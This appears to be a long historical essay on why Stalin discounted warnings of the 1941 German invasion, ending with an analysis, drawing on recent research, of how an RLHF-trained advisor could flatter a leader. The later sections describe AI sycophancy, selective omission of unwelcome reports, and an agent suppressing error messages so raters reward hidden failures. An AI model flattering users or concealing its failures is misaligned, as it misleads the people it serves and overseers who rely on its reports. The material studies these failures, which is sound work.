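Levy and Bar-Joseph (2009) argue in *Conscious Action and Intelligence Failure* that officials sometimes knowingly withhold or soften information to protect themselves, to please a superior, or because they are confident that they know better. In their view, the usual explanations of surprise attacks leave out this deliberate conduct. Historians and political scientists usually attribute such surprises to honest mistakes by analysts, who are overwhelmed by contradictory reports, are deceived by an enemy, or unknowingly fit new evidence to what they already believe.

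Their two cases are Barbarossa and the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973. Before the 1973 attack, the head of Israeli military intelligence, Eli Zeira, refused to activate a secret means of collecting intelligence that could have given warning. He was sure there would be no war, and he had no fear that his prime minister would have him shot. Deliberate conduct can therefore come from overconfidence as well as terror, so the problem can occur even without a dictator.

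The distinction between mistakes and lies matters because they have different remedies. More agents and better analysts can reduce honest error, but they do little good if their chief rewrites their conclusions before passing them on. The distinction is also hard to apply, because the same sentence in a report could be a mistake or a lie, depending on what its author believed. Golikov's reported confession is the main evidence of what he believed, and it is second-hand. He may not have known himself, because his predecessors had been shot and he had a strong reason to find Stalin's arguments convincing.

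There is better evidence of fear. Fitin described his own, and Zhukov wrote in his memoirs that ignoring Stalin's orders would have landed him in "Beria's basement", although Gorodetsky notes that the marshals used their memoirs to shift the blame for 1941 onto Stalin. Gavrilov quotes a German intelligence summary of 12 June 1941, ten days before the invasion, that listed indecision and "fear of responsibility" among the characteristics of Soviet commanders. The summary mixed observation with prejudice about Russians, but German intelligence had no reason to make excuses for the Red Army.

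Bar-Joseph concludes that the professionals who saw the intelligence were certain of war and either gave way to Stalin or pleased him because they feared for their lives. This seems too sweeping. Zhukov and Timoshenko pressed for precautions from May onwards, and Stalin kept them in their posts. Boris Shaposhnikov, a former chief of the General Staff, had advised keeping the main forces behind the old border. Stalin rejected the advice, but Shaposhnikov later served as deputy defence commissar. Disagreement was dangerous but not always fatal, and officials could not tell in advance which disagreements Stalin would forgive. The safest course for someone without Zhukov's standing was to guess Stalin's view and stay close to it.

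His officials' caution then gave Stalin more reason to trust his own judgement. *Intelligence Success and Failure* (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018), a review of a book on intelligence failures, describes a cycle in which a leader's authoritarianism affects his staff and they reinforce his misplaced confidence. When Stalin read in March that the warnings were probably disinformation, he may have taken this as the independent opinion of Golikov, his military intelligence chief, but Golikov had good reason to repeat what Stalin already thought.

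Some intelligence reached Stalin despite his officials' fear. The book under review, by Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott, compares June 1941 with the battle for Moscow that autumn, when Stalin accepted reports that Japan would not attack Siberia and moved large forces west. His officials had at least as much reason to fear him by then. Bar-Joseph and McDermott think he had learned from the disaster, but Dahl finds their evidence thin, since it is mostly that Stalin listened the second time. The news from Japan was also welcome, because it let him use the Siberian divisions he badly needed at Moscow.

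## Was Stalin's conviction a reasonable reading of the evidence?

Stalin was wrong about the invasion, but a careful reader of the same reports might have been wrong too, at least for a time. Historians who agree about most of the documents still disagree about how far this excuses him.

### Blame and excuse

David Murphy puts the whole blame on Stalin. The best argument for his position is that the warnings came from unconnected people, including a Luftwaffe officer in Berlin, a journalist in Tokyo and guards on the Soviet frontier. Golikov softened some reports, but this does little to excuse Stalin, who had created the fear that made officials soften them. Steury accepts Murphy's verdict but objects that he counts too many reports as warnings. This objection weakens Murphy's case more than Steury allows, because it means the real warnings were harder to pick out in 1941.

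In Gorodetsky's account, Stalin knew that his army was not ready and that Soviet arms factories could not compete with a Germany that controlled much of Europe's industry. After Yugoslavia and Greece fell in April, he could buy time only by giving way to Hitler. The worst danger was that Britain would make peace and leave the Soviet Union to face Germany alone. Soviet leaders had feared another foreign intervention since their civil war, and Gorodetsky thinks this fear shaped how they interpreted every major international event between the wars.

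Stalin's fear of a British-German deal was certainly sincere, because it outlasted the invasion. In his first negotiations with Britain as an ally, he wanted a promise that neither side would make a separate peace, and showed no interest in a second front. In the autumn of 1942 he demanded that Britain put Hess on trial. In 1944 he was still telling Churchill that Hess had taken part in a failed attempt to organise a British-German crusade against Russia.

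But even Gorodetsky calls Stalin's suspicion pathological and says it badly impaired his judgement. Gorodetsky explains very well why Stalin wanted to avoid war in 1941, but less well why Stalin thought he could avoid it.

Molotov defended the decision to distrust the intelligence in postwar conversations with the writer Felix Chuev. Hill (2010), in *Offense, Defence or the Worst of Both Worlds?*, quotes him as saying that he used to spend half a day reading intelligence reports, and that they lacked only the invasion date. Molotov argued that if Moscow had trusted the reports and gone on a war footing, Hitler would have had an excuse to attack earlier. Stalin did not expect to meet the Germans as equals until 1943. Molotov had signed the pact with Germany and had a strong reason to defend it. He also failed to separate the question of whether the reports were true from the question of whether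 it was safe to act on them.

An attack also looked irrational. It would risk a war on two fronts, and Hill points out that Germany was already receiving Soviet supplies and had no obvious need to seize them. He thinks Stalin was arguably right that the invasion was folly, since Germany was poorly prepared for a long war.

Stalin's mistake was to assume that Hitler would see this too. In 1942 Hitler told the Finnish marshal Carl Gustaf Mannerheim that he had had no idea how many tanks the Soviet Union had. According to Steury, he added that he would have invaded anyway. Hitler had planned to beat the Soviet Union quickly, so he had much less reason to fear a second front. His ambitions in the east were also well known. Hill finds it ironic that Soviet leaders overlooked the ideological motive for the invasion.

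### Did Stalin plan to attack first?

In 1985, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had defected to Britain, writing as Viktor Suvorov, offered a different explanation. He claimed that Stalin was about to attack Germany in the summer of 1941 and that Hitler struck just before him. If this were true, Stalin could have ignored the warnings because he expected to attack first. Some right-wing writers in Germany welcomed the theory because it presented Hitler's invasion as a preventive war.

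Suvorov did start from a real puzzle. The Red Army stood too close to the border for a good defence, and it had stripped the guns from its old fortified line. On 5 May Stalin told graduating officers that the army now had to move from defence to offence. By 15 May, Zhukov and Timoshenko had a plan to attack the German forces massing south-east of Warsaw. Zhukov left this plan out of even the full version of his memoirs. Meltyukhov, like Suvorov, believes that Stalin was planning an attack.

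Most historians reject Suvorov's claim that Germany invaded to forestall a Soviet attack, partly because Hitler signed the Barbarossa directive in December 1940, before the Soviet build-up that Suvorov describes began in March 1941. German generals did not think they were forestalling an attack either. Steury quotes Halder explaining the reasons for Barbarossa: "we cannot expect them to do us the favor of attacking."

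The plan of 15 May doesn't support the theory either. Zhukov and Timoshenko were responding to the German build-up, and noted that Germany had already mobilised and could strike before the Red Army had deployed. According to testimony attributed to Zhukov, Stalin sharply rejected the idea of a pre-emptive strike before he received the plan.

The army was also in no condition to carry it out. By Hill's figures, the Soviet mobilisation plan allotted 6.5 million men to the western part of the country, but about 2.9 million were there on 22 June. Many mechanised units were badly under strength, and the second line of troops was too far back to follow up a success.

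Gorodetsky also caught Suvorov misquoting his sources. A Soviet general had written that the army was forced to defend with reserves it had intended for a counter-attack. In Suvorov's version, the army had intended them for an offensive. Soviet doctrine called for carrying a war into enemy territory only after the covering forces had absorbed the enemy's first attack. Soviet memoirs mention no order to attack, and the Germans never captured one. Suvorov admits that nobody has seen Stalin's plan and says Stalin destroyed it.

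Gorodetsky prefers an older explanation for the odd deployment, that Stalin meant it as a show of strength. That purpose wouldn't make the deployment a good one, and the commander in Kiev complained at the time that it amounted to passive defence.

Stalin probably meant to attack Germany eventually. Hill thinks Stalin was preparing for a war in 1942 or 1943. This gave him a strong reason to hope the warnings were false, because a German attack in June 1941 would catch his army halfway through its expansion.

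### What British analysts thought

The best evidence that an honest reader could have been wrong comes from London. British analysts had decrypted German signals, and none of them risked execution for contradicting the prime minister. Unlike Moscow, London also had a central body for comparing intelligence, the Joint Intelligence Committee, which brought together the heads of the armed services' intelligence branches under a Foreign Office chairman, William Cavendish-Bentinck.

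*The Evolution of British Intelligence Assessment, 1940-41* (Tang, 1999) shows how badly this arrangement worked that spring. On 5 April, two days after Churchill wrote his message to Stalin about the German tanks, the committee's assessment staff forecast that Germany would win in the Balkans and attack Gibraltar through Spain "immediately thereafter". Francis Davidson, the director of military intelligence, thought Germany would enter Spain before June and would not attack Russia, while Cavendish-Bentinck believed the opposite.

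By 22 April Cavendish-Bentinck had come to share Davidson's view of Spain. Davidson told the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, that an early German move to the south-west seemed "almost a certainty". Cavendish-Bentinck accepted his timing but pointed out that no large German forces were moving towards the Spanish border. The staff repeated the warning on 23 April, when Germany had 59 divisions in the east.

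British analysts had understood an earlier German plan to take Gibraltar but missed Hitler's cancellation of it on 28 January. *The Russo-German Alliance* (Rossi, 1949) describes a directive of 12 November 1940 in which taking Gibraltar was one of the main steps in a plan to isolate Britain. Tang traces the analysts' error to the assumption that Germany's first aim was to defeat Britain, and Stalin assumed much the same.

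In April and May, decrypts showed German troops moving steadily east, but diplomats saw no sign of a quarrel between Berlin and Moscow. According to War History Online's *A Terrible Mistake*, a popular account, British analysts wondered whether Hitler was using the troops to pressure Stalin in secret talks. The Foreign Office had long assumed that the pact would become an alliance, and Gorodetsky cites a Joint Intelligence Committee paper of 23 May as part of his evidence for this. He finds that London kept interpreting the build-up as pressure for concessions until the first week of June.

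This is a strong defence of Stalin's judgement in April and May. British officials had excellent intelligence and no reason to flatter him, yet they came very close to the ultimatum reading. They had their own bias, since they worried most about threats to Britain, but their mistake shows that people could misread the evidence without being terrified of Stalin.

The British had earlier shared Stalin's view, but that does not excuse him for keeping it in the last two weeks before the invasion, after they had changed their minds. Moscow also had sources that London lacked. One of them, Harnack, reported that Germany had chosen officials to run the economy of occupied Soviet territory, which was hard to explain if Germany only wanted better terms of trade.

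### How much is a warning worth?

Asking how much each report should have changed Stalin's mind is one way to separate reasonable doubt from error. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A report that was about equally likely in either case has a ratio close to 1 and should have changed his mind very little.

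Suppose Stalin starts with a 20 per cent chance of an attack, or odds of 1 to 4. (All the numbers here are invented.) He receives a British warning. Britain wants him in the war, so it is 80 per cent likely to warn him even if no attack is coming, and 90 per cent likely if one is. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 80, or 1.125. Multiplying the odds by this ratio raises his estimate only from 20 to 22 per cent.

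Further warnings multiply the odds again only if they are independent. If one British campaign produces ten warnings, the last nine add no evidence to the first. But suppose Stalin gets reports from two independent sources in Berlin, and each report is four times as likely if an attack is coming than if it is not. The first raises his estimate of the chance of attack from 20 per cent to 50, and the second raises it to 80.

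| Evidence received | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20% |
| One British warning | 1.125 | 22% |
| Ten British warnings from one campaign | 1.125 | 22% |
| Ten independent British warnings | about 3.2 | 45% |
| Two independent Berlin reports | 16 | 80% |

On these figures, two good agents in Berlin should have moved Stalin further than any number of messages from one British campaign.

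The real Berlin sources were not quite as good as the hypothetical ones. Harnack and Schulze-Boysen worked in different ministries but reported through the same station, and they had wrongly predicted an ultimatum. If the second report has a likelihood ratio of only 2, the estimate ends at 67 per cent instead of 80, which is still far too high for a leader to dismiss.

The troops on the border pose a different problem, because Stalin also had to consider that Germany might issue an ultimatum. Suppose he gives an attack without demands a 20 per cent chance, an ultimatum 40 per cent, and neither 40 per cent. Suppose also that a hundred German divisions on the border are 90 per cent likely if Germany plans either one, and 10 per cent likely if it plans neither. Once he sees the divisions, the chance of an attack rises to 31 per cent and the chance of an ultimatum to 62 per cent.

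The ultimatum is still twice as likely as the attack. A convincing threat requires much the same army as a real invasion, so better counts of the divisions would not have helped. To tell the two apart, Stalin needed evidence that would look different in each case, such as Harnack's news about the occupation officials or the German ships that left Riga without finishing their loading.

### When doubt became error

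Stalin's doubts stopped being reasonable when he extended his distrust of British warnings to his own spies, as he probably did with the report from Prague. By treating independent sources as one campaign, he lost the main advantage of having spies in several places.

Calling Schulze-Boysen a disinformer also made little sense. If the Germans controlled him, they must have wanted Moscow to expect an attack. But a Germany about to invade would have wanted Moscow to relax, and it did use the "Lyceum man" to say that war was unlikely. The Germans had reason to plant a false warning only if they were bluffing, and Stalin still needed to find out whether they were.

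He also came to treat warnings as evidence of how large the plot was. Steury writes that once Stalin believed in a conspiracy to deceive him, he took the slightest ambiguity or hint of an ulterior motive as confirmation. Gorodetsky repeats a story, again from Kumanev's 1989 Pravda article, that Schulenburg told the Russians the exact date of the attack a week in advance. Stalin supposedly told the Politburo that disinformation had now reached the level of ambassadors. Schulenburg does not seem to have known the date, so that detail is doubtful. If Stalin's remark is genuine, he took a warning from a very unusual source as a sign that the plot had spread.

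Stalin was giving these warnings a likelihood ratio below 1. If a warning is 60 per cent likely when an attack is coming and 80 per cent likely when it isn't, hearing it should lower the estimated chance of an attack from 20 per cent to about 16. This could make sense for a source that mostly raises false alarms. But then silence from that source would be evidence of an attack, and Stalin should have grown more worried whenever the warnings stopped. There is no indication that he did, and if warnings and silence both reassured him, no report could have changed his mind.

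The ultimatum reading was easier to test, because it implied that Germany would make demands. The TASS communiqué gave Berlin an opening to make them but, as Gorodetsky notes, the German authorities did not publish it. A government that wanted concessions would probably have taken the opening, so each further day of silence was evidence against the ultimatum reading. Yet the Kremlin kept believing it until late on the morning of the invasion. On 27 June Molotov admitted to Cripps that nobody had expected war without some discussion or an ultimatum. This is better evidence of what the leadership believed than his complaint on the radio five days earlier, because it was embarrassing to admit.

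Hill suggests that Stalin was suffering from something like cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of believing something that conflicts with what one has chosen to do. Once he had rejected a pre-emptive strike, accepting the warnings meant accepting that his army would meet the attack half-prepared. Hill admits that no psychologist ever questioned Stalin about it, but the timing fits. Soviet appeasement of Germany became more blatant in late May and June, as the evidence grew stronger.

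### Precautions against an unlikely attack

Even if Stalin had been right to put the chance of an attack at only 20 per cent, he would still have had to decide separately how far to prepare the army for one.

The British false alarm over Spain illustrates this. On 23 April Churchill put an expedition to seize Portuguese islands in the Atlantic on 48 hours' notice. The forecast behind it was wrong, but the mistake did little harm because the expedition never sailed. A few months earlier, Tang writes, the Chiefs of Staff had talked him out of occupying Atlantic islands before there was firmer evidence, partly because of how Spain might react. They distinguished between preparing for the danger they feared and doing something that could bring it on.

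Stalin took some quiet precautions. Starting in late April, he moved troops west from Siberia and the Far East, and he brought some divisions up to strength under the pretext of large exercises. But on the night of 13 June, Admiral Kuznetsov could not get his permission to put the fleet on alert. Kuznetsov recalled that Stalin did not rule out an invasion. When Zhukov and Timoshenko asked to mobilise and move troops to the border, Stalin answered, "That means war!" If the officers' self-serving memoirs are accurate, Stalin refused to take further precautions against an invasion he thought possible.

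Stalin held back because he thought preparing might provoke the Germans, which is a serious argument. Suppose the Soviet Union would suffer 100 units of loss from an attack if its army was unready and 60 if it was on alert. With a 20 per cent chance of an attack, the expected loss is 20 units without an alert and 12 with one. The alert would do more harm than good only if it raised the chance of an attack above 33 per cent. General mobilisation might conceivably have done that, but dispersing aircraft or positioning anti-tank guns seems much less likely to have done so.

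Hill notes that the fear of provoking Germany kept front-line units from maintaining even an elementary anti-tank defence. Stalin also let German aircraft photograph Soviet territory. According to Zhukov, at the end of May Stalin even agreed to let German teams look for the graves of soldiers killed in the First World War. Concessions like these made an attack easier. They made little sense even if Stalin expected an ultimatum, because he would have needed an army that was ready in case he refused the demands.

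Alerting the army would not have made up for its poor deployment or its shortages of fuel and ammunition. Hill still thinks that a defensive deployment, with only part of the forces ready to fight, would have let far more of the border troops help wear down the German army. Stalin finally allowed some precautions on 18 and 19 June, and the Germans did not attack earlier because of them.

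## Would an AI advisor tuned to please Stalin have strengthened his conviction?

An advisor tuned to please Stalin would probably have made him surer that no attack was coming, especially if it also chose which reports he read. No such advisor existed, so this judgement rests on how developers train language models today and on experiments with people who use them. Two of the best experiments seem to conflict. In one, an ordinary chatbot left people more confident in a wrong idea. In the other, a chatbot that clearly favoured its users' views still moved them away from their first inclination.

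### How approval training works

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback to tune a language model to people's approval. Raters read two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The developers use many such choices to train a second system, the reward model, to score any answer by how much raters would like it. In the usual version, if two scores differ by 2 points, raters would choose the higher-scoring answer about 88 per cent of the time.

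The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. They subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the original model, so that the model doesn't lose its other abilities. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best trade-off gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability × exp(reward/β). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) builds its analysis on this result, though its β is the inverse of the one used here.

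Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model asked to explain a warning from Berlin answers "provocation" 30 per cent of the time and "attack" 70 per cent. Stalin's ratings give "provocation" a reward 2 points higher, and β is 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.4, the weight of "provocation" rises from 0.3 to 2.2, while the weight of "attack" stays at 0.7. After tuning, the model answers "provocation" 76 per cent of the time (2.2 / 2.9), although the tuning added no information about Germany.

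Training of this kind acts like a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7.4 in favour of a provocation, but with no evidence behind it. Its effect depends on how sure the original model was and on how strongly the ratings favour one answer:

| Original chance of answering "provocation" | After training with a reward advantage of 2 | After training with a reward advantage of 4 |
|---|---|---|
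| 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 30% | 76% | 96% |
| 10% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that training hardly changes a model's answer if the model is already confident of it. The bottom row shows that this holds under mild training, but less so as the reward advantage grows.

Approval training does not always favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected him, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Whether an advisor trained on Stalin's approval would have learned to agree with him therefore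 depends on which replies he would have rewarded.

### Ratings given at the briefing

Stalin could have rewarded agreement without enjoying flattery. Suppose he wants the truth, and the probability that he chooses an answer equals his confidence that it is correct. If he is 88 per cent sure that a warning is a provocation, he will choose "provocation" 88 per cent of the time, which gives that answer the reward advantage of 2 used in the example. With β at 1, training multiplies the model's odds by Stalin's own odds. If he then treats the model's answer as a second opinion, he counts his own belief twice.

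Stalin would have rated the advisor's answers before the invasion, and only events could have corrected those ratings. On 17 June, he called Schulze-Boysen, one of the best Soviet sources in Berlin, a disinformer. A system trained on that reaction would have learned to distrust Schulze-Boysen five days before the invasion proved him right.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the timing of ratings matters. Their simulated customers asked a chatbot which of three products to buy, if any, and only the chatbot could see the full specifications. When customers rated the service straight after the conversation, training on those ratings made them more satisfied, but the real value of their purchases fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options were 8K, when none was. When customers rated the chatbot after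 learning how the purchase had turned out, both satisfaction and real value rose.

The chatbots were small, and another language model played the customers, but a follow-up with human participants also favoured the later ratings. The reason for the effect should apply to other kinds of advice. An early rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and the advice shapes that expectation. A customer finds out fairly soon whether his television is 8K, but Stalin did not find out that reassurance was wrong until Germany invaded on 22 June. Before then, each predicted invasion date that passed without an attack would have made a reassuring advisor look better.

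Raters also favour agreement when they have no stake in the belief. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which found in existing preference data that people are more likely to choose a response if it matches the user's views. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because he will reward a reply that repeats his own mistake. They have not tested this, but it fits an advisor tuned to please Stalin, since he would have both asked the questions and rated the answers.

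### A misleading file of true reports

An advisor can also please a leader without saying anything false, by choosing which reports he sees. Suppose 40 true reports arrive, of which 28 point to an attack and 12 do not. The advisor passes on 30 per cent of the reports that point to an attack and 90 per cent of the rest. On average, Stalin receives 8.4 reports that point to an attack and 10.8 that don't. About 56 per cent of the reports he receives don't point to an attack, although 70 per cent of the reports that arrived did.

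Stalin could check every report in this file and find nothing wrong. If he knew the two rates, he could recover the original 28 and 12 by dividing 8.4 by 0.3 and 10.8 by 0.9. But he could learn the rates only by seeing what the advisor had left out.

Approval training can produce such an advisor because raters reward only what they can see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives the example of an AI agent that has to install software while a human rater reads a log of its work. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If a program is missing from the log, the agent may never have tried to install it, or the installation may have failed and the agent hidden the error. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely enough, his ratings teach the agent to hide its failures. A leader who saw little in his file from Berlin might similarly assume that there had been little to report.

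Tests that look only for false statements would miss this behaviour. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition that covers it. Under this definition, a response is sycophantic if the user has signalled a view, the response shifts towards that view, and the shift makes the response a worse guide to the truth. A response can meet this definition by leaving out relevant alternatives, even if everything it says is correct.

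### How sycophantic are current models?

Researchers have no single scale for sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring it, from asking the model "Are you sure?" to giving it the biography of an invented user. None of the studies it reviews measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. The results are therefore hard to compare, but they consistently indicate that sycophancy is common.

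Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small models multiple-choice questions together with a user's wrong opinion. On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7 per cent of the time (range 46.6 to 95.1 per cent). It made almost no difference whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. These models would presumably have agreed with a Kremlin clerk as readily as with Stalin, whereas an advisor trained on Stalin's approval would learn Stalin's own opinions. The models were already old by 2025, and newer ones may agree with wrong opinions less often.

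A model can also become more sycophantic when developers only mean to make it friendlier. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models on real conversations after rewriting the chatbot's replies in a warmer style. The warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals'. When users stated a false belief, the gap grew to 11 points, and the warm models were about 40 per cent more likely to affirm the belief. They did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of ability, so a developer who relied on those tests might not have noticed the change.

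Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models on rewritten examples rather than approval ratings, so their experiment shows a different way of producing the same fault. It also fits Stalin's case rather badly, because he wanted facts from his intelligence chiefs, not sympathy. The models they trained to be cold and concise were mostly at least as accurate as the originals. But a curt advisor could still learn which conclusions its user liked.

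Approval training has also gone wrong in public. Wang and colleagues recall that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after many people criticized it for uncritically mirroring users' sentiments. Shapira and colleagues cite an account in which OpenAI attributes this kind of lapse to giving too much weight to short-term signs of users' preferences.

Developers have since reported progress. *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a fact-checking note based on company announcements, cites Anthropic's finding that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower for sycophancy than its earlier Opus 4.1, and OpenAI's finding of substantial improvements in GPT-5. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties, a much broader claim than a sycophancy score. All of these are companies' assessments of their own products.

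An outside comparison is less encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 54 models from eight companies the same 60 opening messages, each describing a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no clear trend since 2024. The companies' reports could still be accurate, because a model can stop endorsing false claims and still favour the user's side of open questions, which made up most of what Stalin had to decide in June 1941.

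### A false rule and growing confidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied how a model's answers affect the person who reads them, which measurements of the answers alone do not show. They gave 557 people an old puzzle about number sequences. Each participant saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated how likely the guess was to be correct. A chatbot then supplied another sequence that fitted the rule, and the participant could revise the guess. There were three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people start with a narrower guess, such as "goes up by two".

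The researchers varied how the chatbot picked its sequences. Only 5.9 per cent of people found the rule when they used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with no special instructions on how to pick them. The figure was 8.4 per cent when the researchers told the chatbot to confirm people's guesses, so ordinary GPT-5.1 was about as unhelpful as a chatbot designed to confirm. It was 29.5 per cent when people received even numbers from a random list, regardless of their guesses.

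Confidence changed even more than success. People using ordinary GPT-5.1 became 5.4 points more confident on a scale from 0 to 100, while those shown random sequences became 56.8 points less confident. About 70 per cent of the random-sequence group never found the rule, but most had at least discovered that their first idea was wrong. Stalin would have benefited from the same kind of doubt, because he could have seen the need to prepare for an invasion without knowing its date.

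Batista and Griffiths explain the result without assuming that people are foolish or vain. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 has good reason to become more confident, if the sequence is a fair sample. Most fair samples from the even numbers wouldn't fit that guess, so a match would be strong evidence for it. But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it fitted the guess, the match is no evidence at all. A rational person who doesn't know this will grow surer of whatever he guessed first. Across many such people with different first guesses, the confirmations bring the group no closer to the truth.

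The chatbot gave no false information, because 8-10-12 does follow the rule. The experiment therefore resembles the file of 40 true reports, whose selection is misleading. But it was an abstract game that took about five minutes, and nobody had a reputation or a country at stake.

### Arguments that changed people's minds

Conlon and Schwardmann studied decisions instead of guesses. About 1,500 Americans each faced ten of 30 tasks, which included investing money, estimating a tax bill and deciding how much to give a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked for a few minutes to a chatbot. Some talked to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, and others to a version instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

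The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. 62 per cent of its arguments supported the user's leaning, and it agreed with users and flattered them in all 30 tasks. Yet it moved people away from their first leaning. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely choices vary) apart in their choices. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, with each side moving roughly 0.1 towards the other. People's errors also became slightly smaller in tasks with a correct answer.

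Few researchers expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

The more sycophantic version raised the share of supporting arguments to 77 per cent, and most of the benefit disappeared. Its users were no more polarised than people who had no chat, but not measurably less polarised either. Sycophancy did move people towards their first leaning, but in the ordinary chatbot, useful information had a larger effect in the other direction. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people had overlooked some of the arguments against their leaning, so they could learn something new even when only a minority of the arguments opposed it. People may also have discounted the flattery.

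### Evidence or arguments

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, partly because their comparison groups differ. Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with a source of unbiased examples. They had no group without a chatbot, so their result shows that biased evidence is worse than unbiased evidence, but not that it is worse than no evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbots with no chat at all.

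The chatbots also played different roles in the two studies. In the number game, people could learn about the hidden rule only from the sequences that the chatbot supplied. If it left out the ones that would have refuted a guess, people had no other way to learn that those sequences followed the rule. In the 30 tasks, people already had a full description of the decision, and the chatbot added arguments that they could judge for themselves, even if they came from a flatterer. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but it fits both results.

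The effect also depends on how biased the advisor is. Conlon and Schwardmann's estimates imply that the ordinary chatbot raised a given argument about 40 per cent of the time if it supported the user's view and 26 per cent if it opposed it, compared with about 45 and 15 per cent for the more sycophantic version. If an advisor filtered the 40 reports at the ordinary chatbot's rates, 60 per cent of those reaching Stalin would still point to an attack. At the more sycophantic version's rates, only 45 per cent would. This is only an illustration, since intelligence reports are not arguments in a chat, but it suggests that moderate sycophancy would weaken strong evidence without reversing it.

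The advisor's role in the Kremlin would therefore have mattered a great deal. If it had discussed reports that Stalin had already read, the 30 tasks would be the better guide. After the Berlin network's report of 17 June, even a fairly sycophantic advisor might have asked why Germany had appointed officials to run the Soviet economy if it only wanted concessions.

If the advisor had chosen or summarised the reports, the number game would be the better guide. This role seems more likely, because the services were sending Stalin far more than he could easily compare. A machine that picked out the most important documents would have suited his dislike of analysis, and he might have thought it free of opinion because it only passed on what the agents had written.

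### The case for amplification

An advisor that only selected reports would have had plenty of reassuring ones to choose from, because German intelligence had supplied them. If it ranked reports by how well Stalin had received similar ones, it would have put the reassuring report from the "Lyceum man" near the top of the file, with its source correctly named, and Schulze-Boysen's warnings near the bottom. That ranking alone would have made the German deception more effective.

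The advisor could also have explained away whatever remained. Shapira and colleagues show that when training is strong, a few rare answers with extremely high rewards can determine the result. For Stalin, those might have been answers alleging a British intrigue he had not thought of. A language model could have built such an explanation for every new warning from facts about Cripps, Hess and the London newspapers.

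Even a small increase in Stalin's confidence could have affected his decisions, although he was already convinced and Golikov was already telling him much of what he wanted to hear. With the invented losses used earlier, a Stalin who saw a 20 per cent chance of an attack had reason to refuse an alert only if he thought it would raise that chance above 33 per cent. If an advisor had talked him down to 5 per cent, he would have had reason to refuse if he thought the alert would raise the chance above about 8 per cent. A much smaller fear of provoking Germany would then have been enough for him to refuse.

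Stalin allowed some precautions on 18 and 19 June. An advisor that had a good answer to each of that week's reports might have persuaded him to delay them a few days longer. Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar pattern on a small scale. Their more sycophantic chatbot made people surer of their choices than the ordinary one did, although it seems to have reduced their errors less.

### The case for challenge

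Approval training slows a model's response to evidence but does not necessarily stop it. Suppose the original model would have answered "provocation" 30 per cent of the time in April and, after reading the reports of May and June, only 10 per cent of the time. With a constant reward advantage of 2 for that answer, the tuned advisor's figure falls from 76 to 45 per cent, so by mid-June it would have answered "attack" more often than not, despite its training. The reward multiplies the odds of "provocation" by 7.4, and the two independent Berlin reports from the earlier example, with a combined likelihood ratio of 16, would more than cancel that bias.

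Stalin might also have rewarded some disagreement, since he kept Zhukov, who argued with him. Ordinary users do not seem to want unlimited flattery either. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. If Stalin had similar tastes, an advisor trained on his approval would have stopped well short of agreeing with him completely.

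Both arguments depend on his ratings staying moderate, but his known reactions suggest otherwise. He reacted more angrily to the Berlin report in June than to the Prague warning in April, although the evidence had become stronger. If the reward advantage had risen from 2 to 4 over those weeks, the tuned advisor would have become more reassuring as the danger grew, answering "provocation" 86 per cent of the time in June even though the original model's figure had fallen to 10 per cent.

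An advisor that disagreed with Stalin only over details would not have helped much either. Stalin could tolerate an argument with Zhukov about where to put troops and still punish anyone who claimed that Hitler was about to attack. A system trained on such reactions could learn to be frank about everything except the most important question, whether an attack was coming.

### One ruler and a thousand volunteers

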